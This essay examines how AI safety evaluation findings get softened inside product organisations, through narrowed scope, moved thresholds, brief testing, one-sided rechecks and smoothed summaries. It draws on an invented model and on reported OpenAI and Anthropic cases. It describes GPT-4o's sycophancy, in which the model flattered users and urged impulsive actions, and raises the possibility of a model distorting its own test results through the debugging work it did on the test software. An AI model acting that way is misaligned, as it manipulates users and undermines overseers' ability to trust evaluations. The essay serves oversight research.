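# Safety evaluators inside product organisations: how their findings come under pressure, and how to protect them

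## Evaluators, translators and the release decision

Companies that develop large AI models test them for danger before release. Safety evaluators do this work, either by testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour or by checking that its safeguards hold. One evaluator might measure how much a model helps a beginner with laboratory work on pathogens, while another tries to talk the model out of refusing harmful requests. Each produces findings, which are written conclusions about risk with the evidence for them.

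Someone then has to turn the test results into launch advice, an executive summary or a published safety report. That person is called a translator here, though this is not a standard job title. Translators may be policy staff, programme managers or committee members, and in a small team the evaluator may also be the translator. Evaluators and translators often work in or near a product organisation, the part of a company that its leaders judge by what it ships, when it ships and how well it sells.

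### From threat description to system card

The model Heron and all its scores are invented. Heron's maker roughly follows the procedure in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which OpenAI tests its models for catastrophic risks.

Specialists first describe how a model could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For Heron, they worry about someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological weapon. They then set the level of ability at which a model needs strong safeguards before release. OpenAI calls this level "High", and a model reaches it if it can give such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

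Evaluators can't test the threat directly, so they design proxy tests. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Evaluators also choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. Heron's evaluators write 200 troubleshooting questions and set that score at 70%.

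The next step is testing, which aims to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI uses a version that hardly ever refuses, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software. Even so, it treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Heron answers 132 of the 200 questions correctly (66%) and runs out of time on another 14.

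Heron's score of 66% does not settle whether it is below the threshold, because eight correct answers among the 14 unfinished questions would have brought it to exactly 70%. OpenAI leaves this step to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including the soundness of the tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy for meeting Californian and European law, says the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. Heron's evaluator takes the same view. In her finding, she gives the score, explains the unfinished questions, concludes that she cannot rule out the dangerous level, and recommends a slower study with human novices in a laboratory.

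If the company accepts that Heron may be over the threshold, it needs a second file, on safeguards. OpenAI's version lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well it works, the risk that remains, and any notable limitations of the information.

The translator now has to fit a twelve-page finding onto one page. The translator can put the unfinished questions in the first sentence, put them in a footnote or leave them out, and "Heron scored below the threshold mark" is true in all three versions. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, does some of this work. It reads the reports and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or call for stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. OpenAI wants any further steps the group recommends to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe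 harm.

The group advises, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can act without its participation. A committee of the board can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. The chief executive and the board therefore hold stop authority, the formal power to block or delay a release, and the evaluators have none.

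An override is a decision by someone senior to release a model despite an adverse finding. It need not be misconduct, because somebody has to weigh the risk against the benefit and answer for the result. But a decision is an override only if the adverse finding reaches the person making it. If the chief executive sees only the words "below the threshold mark", they can approve Heron without overriding anyone.

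A company may go through these steps more than once for the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before it is released to the public.

The system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, comes last and is all that most outsiders will see. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing the model, but it may redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. It also keeps a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

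### Independence, objectivity, incentives and capture

Evaluators are organisationally independent when the people they scrutinise do not control their appointment, pay, scope, budget or reports. Anyone with the organisation chart and the contracts can verify this. Companies set up independence to protect objectivity, but it does not guarantee it, because objectivity is an unbiased state of mind, which can't be verified from those documents. Suppose a foundation pays an outside biologist to examine Heron, and she picks her own tests and publishes without asking anyone. She is fully independent but still biased. She has argued in print for ten years that no language model could teach laboratory skills, and she dismisses the 14 unfinished questions as a technicality.

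Incentive misalignment is a gap between what a company rewards its evaluators for and what accurate reporting requires. For example, the evaluator who tested Heron might be due a bonus if the model launches by March. If she reports the unfinished questions anyway and the launch slips to May, she loses the money. Her finding is sound despite her incentives, but a company that expects this every time is relying on its evaluators' character. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that researchers and engineers have strong reasons to develop and deploy quickly, and that they might play down worrying results "consciously or not".

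An evaluation team is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the people whose work it checks. For example, a team might start by asking Heron's developers which tests they find useful and, three years later, be retiring a few tests each quarter because they produce "noise". The retired tests are nearly always the ones that delay launches. Nobody ordered this, and every member would sincerely say that the team is neutral, so their sincerity is poor evidence either way. Bad incentives can cause capture, but so can friendship with the developers or dependence on them for information, so rewriting the bonus scheme might change nothing.

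### Four reporting lines

A reporting line is the chain of managers who direct, rate, pay and can dismiss a person. Safety evaluators can have broadly four kinds of reporting line.

An evaluator in a product team reports to a manager who has to release Heron. That manager receives the findings and also writes the evaluator's performance review. In a research group, the evaluator's manager is responsible for building models, so the pressure comes less from the sales calendar and more from concern for the standing of the group's own work. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often run the evaluations during training themselves, although a separate team may test it again before release.

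A separate safety division has its own head, who can meet the head of product as an equal. Both still report to the chief executive, who wants a safe product and a successful launch and usually makes the final decision on both. Only the fourth placement, under the board of directors, removes the executives' control over the evaluators' appointment, pay and budget. Companies also change these reporting lines. In July 2026, for instance, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive over both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role.

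People easily confuse whom an evaluator reports to with where she sits. An evaluator who sits beside Heron's developers hears that they swapped the model version on Tuesday, or that the time limit in the test is shorter than any real user would face. She can sit there and still have a safety director in another building set her pay and receive her findings. Some teams have their own floor, name and logo, but the head of product approves their budget every year.

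Internal auditors have long dealt with this distinction. Their professional association, the Institute of Internal Auditors, reminds boards in *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) that independence from management "does not mean complete isolation". An auditor who never talks to the business will audit the wrong things. The institute allows the head of internal audit to report to a senior manager for administrative purposes, provided the main reporting line runs to the board. So when someone has two bosses on paper, it matters which one can hire and fire them, approves their work plan and hears their results.

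### The three lines model

The same institute maintains the three lines model, which divides up responsibility for risk. Most listed companies use it, according to Schuett, and it is especially popular in finance. The first line owns the risk. At Heron's maker, it consists of the teams that build and ship the model. The second line advises and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the company's risk controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. According to the IIA, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves and funds the audit plan, and hears from that person without managers present.

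The case for a third line is that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett warns that executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

Most evaluators at AI companies belong to the first or second line. An evaluator who maintains the test suite on which a launch depends, or tunes the filter that blocks dangerous requests, is doing first-line work because she is operating one of the company's controls. When she tells the head of product that 66% with 14 unfinished questions is not a pass, she is doing second-line work because she is challenging the owner of the risk. She may do both in one afternoon. The two lines also blur outside AI. The institute reissued the model in July 2026, and Marks complains in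 *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that its new definition of the second line could include almost anyone who gives expert advice. His example is information security staff, who both run controls and advise on them.

An internal auditor examining Heron would ask other questions: who chose 70% and when, why that time limit was chosen, and whether the one-page summary matches the twelve-page finding. The people who ran the tests cannot answer these questions for the board, because internal auditors must not vouch for work they were recently responsible for.

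Moving an evaluation team under the board therefore does not turn it into internal audit. The move changes who can pay and dismiss the evaluators, which may matter a great deal. But if they still run the release tests and advise on the launch, they are taking part in management's decision. The institute's earlier position paper, which it replaced in 2026, called second-line roles "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting line.

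People use the word "auditor" in at least three ways. Schuett separates internal audit in the strict sense, a function that reports to the board, from a looser sense that covers any audit by a company's own staff. Many evaluators are auditors in the looser sense. Schuett found no public sign that the leading AI developers had an internal audit function in the strict sense, so he proposes that they create one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for verification by third parties with deep access to non-public information, and contrasts this with companies "checking their own homework". That definition excludes employees, but it might include an embedded assessor, an outsider given employee-like access to a company to assess it, depending on who pays and who controls the report.

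If Heron's evaluator worked in each of the four placements in turn, the model would still get 132 questions right and run out of time on 14. But her placement could change whether she asks for the laboratory study, how she words her doubt, and whether that doubt is still on the page when the chief executive reads it. How does placement affect findings, and what can a company do about it?

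## How a finding can be softened between test and launch

People can make Heron's result milder at several points between the first list of risks and the published system card without writing anything false. Sometimes a manager presses for this, but a deadline, a small budget or the evaluator's own wish to be helpful can have the same effect. People can also make nearly all of these changes for good reasons, such as dropping a test because it is bad or shortening a summary because readers are busy. Dated records are better evidence of the reason for a change than people's accounts of their motives, even sincere ones, and each stage needs a different record.

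### Narrowing the scope

Evaluators can't report a danger that nobody asked them to look for. Suppose an early version of Heron is found to be unusually persuasive. If the company then removes persuasion from its list of serious risks, evaluators can report accurate and thorough findings on every later version without mentioning how persuasive Heron is.

OpenAI shortened its own list of risks in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A developer can have good reasons for a change like this. Evaluators have limited time, another policy may cover the risk better, and some dangers require knowledge that the company lacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, contains two ordinary examples. Anthropic ran no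 specific tests of its own for chemical weapons because it prioritises biological ones. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with the company to protect secrets.

A list of tests can also be too short because nobody got round to adding to it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o (a tendency to flatter users and agree with them) for some time, but they had no pre-launch test for it when an update made the model markedly more sycophantic.

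A reader needs a dated list of every risk the company considered, including the ones it dropped, to tell a sensible narrowing from a convenient one. The list should record who dropped each risk, why, and any results they had already seen. If persuasion came off Heron's list a year before anyone tested it, the change probably had nothing to do with Heron. The company would need to explain a removal that came a week after a bad result. Even employees may lack this information, which would make it hard for them to notice that a test was missing. In April 2025 a former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

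### Choosing and moving the threshold

Heron's evaluators set their threshold at 70% before they ran the test. If the company now raised it to 75%, the 14 unfinished questions would no longer matter, because even 14 correct answers would lift the score only to 73%. Somebody could argue for 75% in good faith. The questions may have turned out easier than intended, or a laboratory expert may have explained that a novice who gets a quarter of the steps wrong will never finish.

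Anthropic loosened a threshold for one of its biology tests. In the trial, experts with doctorates used the model to write step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures in each set, out of a possible 18. Fewer failures meant a more worrying model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important signal. After further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model now has to be considerably more helpful to raise the same concern. Anthropic thought the new figure better reflected the problems people meet when they carry out a protocol in practice.

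Experts who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, which is on the safe side of both thresholds, so the change did not affect the result. But it widened the apparent safety margin from 2.1 failures to 4.8. Readers can work this out because Anthropic published both thresholds and its reason for the change, but it did not publish the date, which would let them check whether anyone had seen the scores before the change.

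A company can also stop using a test once a model crosses its threshold. Anthropic designed some of its tests only to rule danger out. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score proves little either way. Opus 4.6 crossed most of the thresholds on the company's tests of AI research, scoring 0.6124 against a threshold of 0.6 on one set of tasks. Anthropic concluded that most of these tests no longer gave useful evidence and said it would probably discontinue them.

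The reasoning is fair, since a model can do well on short exercises and still be unable to do a research job. But the company then needed other evidence, and it relied mainly on a survey of its own staff, for which it had set no threshold in advance. It wrote only that it would "broadly expect" a model with the dangerous ability to get "many affirmative responses". Without a number, people can argue afterwards about whether five out of 16 is many. A developer can avoid that argument by writing down, before testing, what it will do if a score crosses the threshold and what other evidence it will accept.

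### Testing too briefly, or with too little effort

An evaluator who gives a model less time, fewer attempts or worse tools will usually find less danger. In one Anthropic exercise, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of computer code run faster. Its best result was a 190-fold speed-up with the company's standard supporting software and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours for a 300-fold one, so the change of software raised the result from about a day of expert work to more than a working week. The company reported both figures. If its evaluators had tried only the standard set-up, they would have reported a much milder finding without hiding anything.

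In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and other outlets repeated the story. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter and also reported that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week for new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The word "reckless" came from someone who was testing models at the time. When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

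These accounts are all based on one newspaper report, and none of them shows that a finding changed. A developer can test faster without losing much if it has automated the work, or if the new model differs little from one it already knows. The last few days of testing may also follow months of tests on unfinished versions. Anthropic, for instance, tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training and used the highest score among them.

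The problem of short deadlines extended beyond OpenAI and beyond 2025. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint about Anthropic. Its releases now came a month or two apart, and he objected that outside testers had "only days". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, had one week to try to get dangerous biological help from the model.

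Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software they were using to test it. A model with hidden aims could in principle use such work to distort its own test results. Anthropic thought the risk was not significant, partly because it had found no evidence of such aims. But some of that evidence may have come from the software the model had helped to debug, which weakens this reason. The company also warned that, as development schedules stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

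Efficient testing and hurried testing can produce the same one-line result, but their records differ. The original test plan shows what the evaluators meant to do, and their notes show what they cut and who agreed to it. The evaluators can also plot the score against the number of attempts. If Heron's score was still rising at the last attempt, they stopped too early, whatever their reason.

### Rechecking only the bad results

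Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff about a threshold in its safety policy, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. It asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the staff who used Claude most. This time Anthropic included people from general research and maintenance roles, because heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who have used a model less also know less about what it can do.

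Eleven of the 16 answered that replacement was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted those last five to clarify their views. It had reason to, since several had given other answers that fitted badly with this one. Some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, and others said it barely sped up their own work. Anthropic reported afterwards that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

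Anthropic went back only to the five people who gave worrying answers, so the rechecking could only lower the number of worrying answers. One of the eleven who gave reassuring answers might have imagined a harder threshold than the company meant, or might have become more impressed with the model after a second look.

The survey also supported Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that catastrophic risk from automated research is very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR non-public material, including the survey questions. The reviewers warned that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. They rated this a minor issue and had no reason to expect that the follow-ups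 had put strong pressure on anyone, though they had seen only summaries.

The messages would show how hard anybody pushed, and a rule written before the answers arrived would show whether the company would also have followed up on odd answers in the other direction. Staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. If the person who estimated 700% had also called replacement unlikely, that pair of answers would have deserved a conversation too.

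### Reading ambiguity as safety

The lowest answer the staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic would still have received 16 reassuring answers. METR considered this a significant issue because the answers were compatible with any level of risk from 0% to 50%. It suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

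The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Anthropic called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and opened it by saying it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) is the tier of protections above the one Anthropic released the model under. The most important question was in a table labelled as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling staff what the survey was for, but it thought the title and opening might make them somewhat more likely to rule ASL-4 out, and that the table's label might lead them to understate what the model could do. It rated these framing problems as minor, along with the small sample.

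A better questionnaire would not have resolved METR's larger doubts. Its earlier randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's own estimates. It also thought Anthropic was asking too narrow a question. If AI ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the direction of the research, it would not have fully replaced the researchers, but progress might still speed up dangerously.

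The coarse answer scale has an ordinary explanation. Anthropic wanted to know whether replacement was more likely than not, so the dividing line was 50%. In the system card, Anthropic also said it was in a "gray zone" where the margin to the threshold was unclear. It prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model and already applied the level of security that its policy required, both as if the model had crossed the threshold, so the classification made less practical difference than it might have. Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the use of a staff survey, but still thought Anthropic was right that it could release the model under its existing protections.

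Evaluators can keep uncertain results visible by reporting them in a separate column. Heron's results would then be 132 correct, 54 wrong and 14 unfinished. If a later table has only two columns, someone has decided what to do with the 14 unfinished results, and the file should record that decision and who made it.

### Trusting user data over testers

Doubts are especially easy to discount when they have no numbers behind them and the case for launching does. OpenAI has described an example from April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used. Automated tests of the update looked generally good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of users on the old one, and the small group seemed to like the update. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch, a practice the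 company informally calls "vibe checks", thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Within two days the company could see that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began to restore the earlier version.

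The user data was weaker evidence than it looked. The update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company then judged the finished model partly by whether users liked it, which is a poor way to detect flattery because people often enjoy it.

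OpenAI does not describe anyone pressuring the testers or changing what they had reported. Their unease reached the people making the decision, who gave it too little weight. The choice was understandable at the time. The testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, some were more concerned about a change of tone and style, and a company that delayed a launch for every hunch would release very little. Afterwards, it would help to have a copy of the testers' notes from before the user data came in, with sample conversations and a guess at what might go wrong, followed by the decision-maker's reasons for going ahead.

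After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence rests on judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

### Smoothing the summary

Anthropic reported the result of its staff survey in three places in the system card, with different amounts of detail. The detailed section gives the first answers (11, three and two) and explains the follow-ups. The overview of the autonomy tests gives the result as "0 of 16 participants", and the account of the release decision near the front gives it as "None of the 16". Someone who read only the two shorter versions would not learn that five people had first answered differently. They would still see some disagreement, because the account of the release decision adds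 that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with powerful enough supporting software.

The short version was also inaccurate. Anthropic wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's more accurate wording was that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR also noticed that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" in the risk report, which slightly overstated the result.

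METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. It published both versions in May 2026, under terms that gave Anthropic a veto over publication.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this view largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any relevant field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. Anthropic appears to have been right about this model, but a survey with these flaws might well have produced the same reassuring result for a more capable one.

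Another detail in the body of the system card was missing from the front. In explaining the release decision, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had been slightly less helpful than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to the experts in the virus trial. About 160 pages later, it noted that the experts with Opus 4.5 had four days for the task, while those with Opus 4.6 had only three. The shorter deadline may therefore partly explain the weaker result.

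Summaries have to leave things out, and a translator who did not run the test may not realise which detail makes the result uncertain. Old drafts can help distinguish an innocent omission from one made under pressure. If the first one-page summary of Heron's result mentioned the unfinished questions and the fourth did not, the comments in between should show who asked for the cut and whether the evaluator saw it.

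All of this takes time, which David Robinson thought OpenAI did not allow. He led the writing of the safety reports that the company published with its major launches, until he resigned in October 2026. In three and a half years there, he oversaw the reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for the Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and was failing to achieve the level of care he believed it needed. Mint quoted his description of a safety approach that "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he also wrote that he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that the pace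 made this next to impossible.

Robinson criticised the company's culture and pace. In the passages that these outlets reported, he did not allege that anyone had altered a finding or told him to soften one. His account is therefore good evidence that a senior translator thought OpenAI was moving too fast, but it does not show that its safety reports were false. A summary could still suffer without the translator or the evaluator changing a result, because a translator with two days might skip the call to the evaluator that one with two weeks would make.

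OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to Mint, it also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

### Leaving things out of the system card

Developers can test a model before adding safeguards, to learn what it can do, and again afterwards, to learn what it will do with them in place. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what companies had published about seven systems and found that most reported only one kind of test. OpenAI reported both for o1. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic reported only results without them for Claude 3.5. For Llama 3.1, Meta said only that it had not detected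 a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do.

To show why the gap matters, Bowen and colleagues ran a small demonstration with questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same, at 70–75%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report with only the knowledge scores would make the two models look equally worrying, while one with only the compliance rates would hide how much o1 could offer anyone who broke its safeguards. The researchers could not get the real pre-safeguard models, so they used a substitute, and they did not present the exercise as a formal safety evaluation.

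Those were models of an earlier generation, and the system card for Opus 4.6 runs to more than 200 pages. It still has gaps, some of which are easily explained. Anthropic does not publish the nuclear results, and it told readers that it had omitted biology tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. Other launches get no system card at all. OpenAI publishes cards for big launches, but it expected the April 2025 update of GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so it did not proactively announce it. It later admitted that its release notes had not said enough about the changes.

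Outside readers can't tell whether a company removed a passage for security or out of embarrassment. A public changelog helps when numbers change after publication. For instance, Anthropic's changelog for Opus 4.6 records that the company lowered one web-search score from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more cases in which the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. A changelog doesn't cover results that were never published, so someone inside the company has to keep a full list of the tests, with the outcome of each and the reason for publishing or withholding it.

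Someone with no stake in the launch can then compare that list with the published version. METR did part of this for the risk report. It found that Anthropic's summaries of the survey and of its internal monitoring were generally consistent with the non-public information METR had received, and it learned of the missing answer during the same correspondence.

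## How incentives change what a safety pass means

A flag is a test result that suggests a model is dangerous. If some flags are softened into passes, every pass becomes less reliable, because someone who reads only the word "pass" can't tell which ones are honest.

### The arithmetic of a pass

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of models like Heron are dangerous, and the tests flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The tests flag 80 of the dangerous models and pass 20. They also flag 90 of the safe models and pass the other 810.

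If evaluators report every result honestly, 830 models pass, and 20 of those (2.4%) are dangerous. Of the 170 models flagged, 80 (47%) are dangerous, so a manager who dismisses a flag as a false alarm is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But a flagged model is almost 20 times as likely to be dangerous as one that passed.

Now suppose someone softens half of the flags into passes, regardless of which ones are right. This adds 40 dangerous models and 45 safe ones to the passes, so 60 of the 915 passed models are dangerous. The chance that a passed model is dangerous rises to 6.6%, nearly three times what it was. Of the 85 remaining flags, 40 are right, which is still 47%, so an outsider who investigated only those flags would see no change in their accuracy.

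Softened reporting would halve the share of models flagged, from 17% to 8.5%, but a company releases too few models for anyone to notice the drop. Over 12 launches, the number David Robinson handled at OpenAI, honest reporting would produce about two flags and softened reporting about one.

A company can also lose flags by double-checking only the models that were flagged. Suppose it retests each of them once and counts the second result. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the second test flags 64 of the 80 dangerous models that the first test caught and passes the other 16. The first test had already missed 20, so 36 of the 100 dangerous models now pass, and the miss rate rises from 20% to 36%.

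The second test also clears 81 of the 90 false alarms, so 64 of the 73 remaining flags, or 88%, are correct. That may be a reasonable trade if the company understands what it is giving up. Anthropic's follow-up to its Opus 4.6 survey was one-sided in the same way, because it covered only the worrying answers. If the two tests share a weakness, such as too short a time limit, the second will tend to make the same mistakes as the first, and both the harm and the benefit will be smaller.

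| What the company does with flags | Dangerous models that pass (of 100) | Safe models that pass (of 900) | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports them all | 20 | 810 | 2.4% | 47% |
| Softens half into passes | 60 | 855 | 6.6% | 47% |
| Retests each once and counts the second result | 36 | 891 | 3.9% | 88% |

### When it pays to report a flag

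Suppose that an evaluator has a flag and thinks only of her own interests. She will report it if

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the flag is right, q is the chance that someone later traces a suppressed flag back to her, L is the penalty she would then suffer, and c is how much she personally loses by causing a delay. The left side is her expected penalty for keeping quiet. It includes p because people rarely look for a suppressed flag if the model turns out to be safe.

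Let c be 1 and L be 20, so that being caught is 20 times as bad for her as causing a delay. After an honest test, p is 0.47. If q is 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.47 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.94, which is less than 1, so she keeps quiet. If q is 0.2, the expected penalty is 1.88 and she reports. The two options are equally bad for her when q is about 0.106.

A company can change any of the four quantities. It can raise q by keeping dated records that the evaluator and her manager cannot delete, and raise L by punishing suppression more severely. It can lower c by making sure that a delay doesn't hurt her pay or promotion. Halving c has the same effect in the formula as doubling q or L. Often c is the easiest to change, because the company already decides her pay and promotion, whereas q and L depend on somebody finding out about the suppression.

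Better tests raise p, which matters because the evaluator withholds her weakest flags first. Even with q at 0.2, she withholds any flag she thinks has less than a 25% chance of being right. A model with a 20% chance of being dangerous is twice as risky as the average one in this example, but she would not report it. Early warnings usually rest on weak evidence, so a company that relies on penalties will tend to learn of dangers late.

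### Collusion between the tester and the tested

The inequality leaves out the influence of Heron's developers, who also lose time if the evaluator reports a flag and so have a reason to reward her for staying silent. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed this problem in an organisation with three levels: a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and an agent who does the productive work. In his example, the agent is a worker who makes parts, and the supervisor is an engineer who inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived.

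If the principal can see every reward that passes between the engineer and the worker, the problem is easy to solve. The principal pays the engineer a fixed wage, which removes any reason to lie, and pays the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. This fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, because the two then do best by under-reporting faults and sharing the worker's extra pay. In Tirole's extreme case, the engineer's reports become worthless and the principal would not hire one.

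Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be something other than money. At Heron's maker, the developers might answer a helpful evaluator's questions first, praise her in performance reviews or ask for her on the next project. A flat salary would not remove any of these rewards. Tirole cites evidence of such alliances from the French sociologist Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information about workshops from the foremen, who mostly sided with their workers.

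Long relationships make these bargains easier to keep, and Tirole thought this helped to explain why organisations hire consultants and move civil servants between posts. The principal can also get better reports by tying the supervisor's reward to a later outcome that reflects true quality. That works for parts that break within a month, but it would work less well for a severe accident with an AI model, which might happen years later or not at all.

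*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds another kind of bargain to Tirole's model, in which the agent rewards the supervisor for not monitoring at all. Heron's maker would find this harder to detect than a false report, because an evaluator who never runs a test has no flag to suppress and leaves almost nothing to trace.

### Rewards for what can be measured

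Testing can also suffer without any bargain. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered employees who have several duties, some easy to measure and others hard. If an employer pays a bonus for an easily measured duty, employees work harder at it and put less effort into the rest. Their example was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

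Suppose someone on Heron's team has 40 hours to divide between preparing the launch and checking whether the time limit in the troubleshooting test was fair. Her manager can see whether the launch is on time, but has no good way to measure how carefully she checked. If she cares only about her pay, and an hour on the launch earns her slightly more than an hour of checking, she will spend all 40 hours on the launch. The company would have to reward an hour of each equally to get both done. Holmstrom (2018) concludes in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his published Nobel lecture, that if an essential task can't be measured at all and competes for the same hours, the best bonus for either task is zero. People on fixed pay still do some work, because they don't dislike all effort.

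The company can therefore encourage care without measuring it perfectly, by reducing the bonus for shipping on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting the work into separate jobs, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a stronger bonus and another does the rest with weaker incentives or none. Heron's maker could put shipping and checking in different jobs, but the problem would return if it rated evaluators by how many tests they finished each week, because they could finish more tests by leaving the 14 unfinished questions alone.

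### Bias that nobody calculates

These economic models all assume that people knowingly choose what benefits them. However, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued that deliberate corruption is the exception, and that most professionals with biased judgement don't notice the pressures gradually slanting their conclusions. They called this process "moral seduction". They were writing about financial auditors after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

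This is partly because people look for evidence in favour of the conclusion they want and examine the evidence against it more critically. They can do this even while sincerely trying to be fair. Moore and colleagues also described how small concessions can grow. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice through. In the second, the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would call the first decision into question. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it, and by the fourth, the auditor and client are covering it up together.

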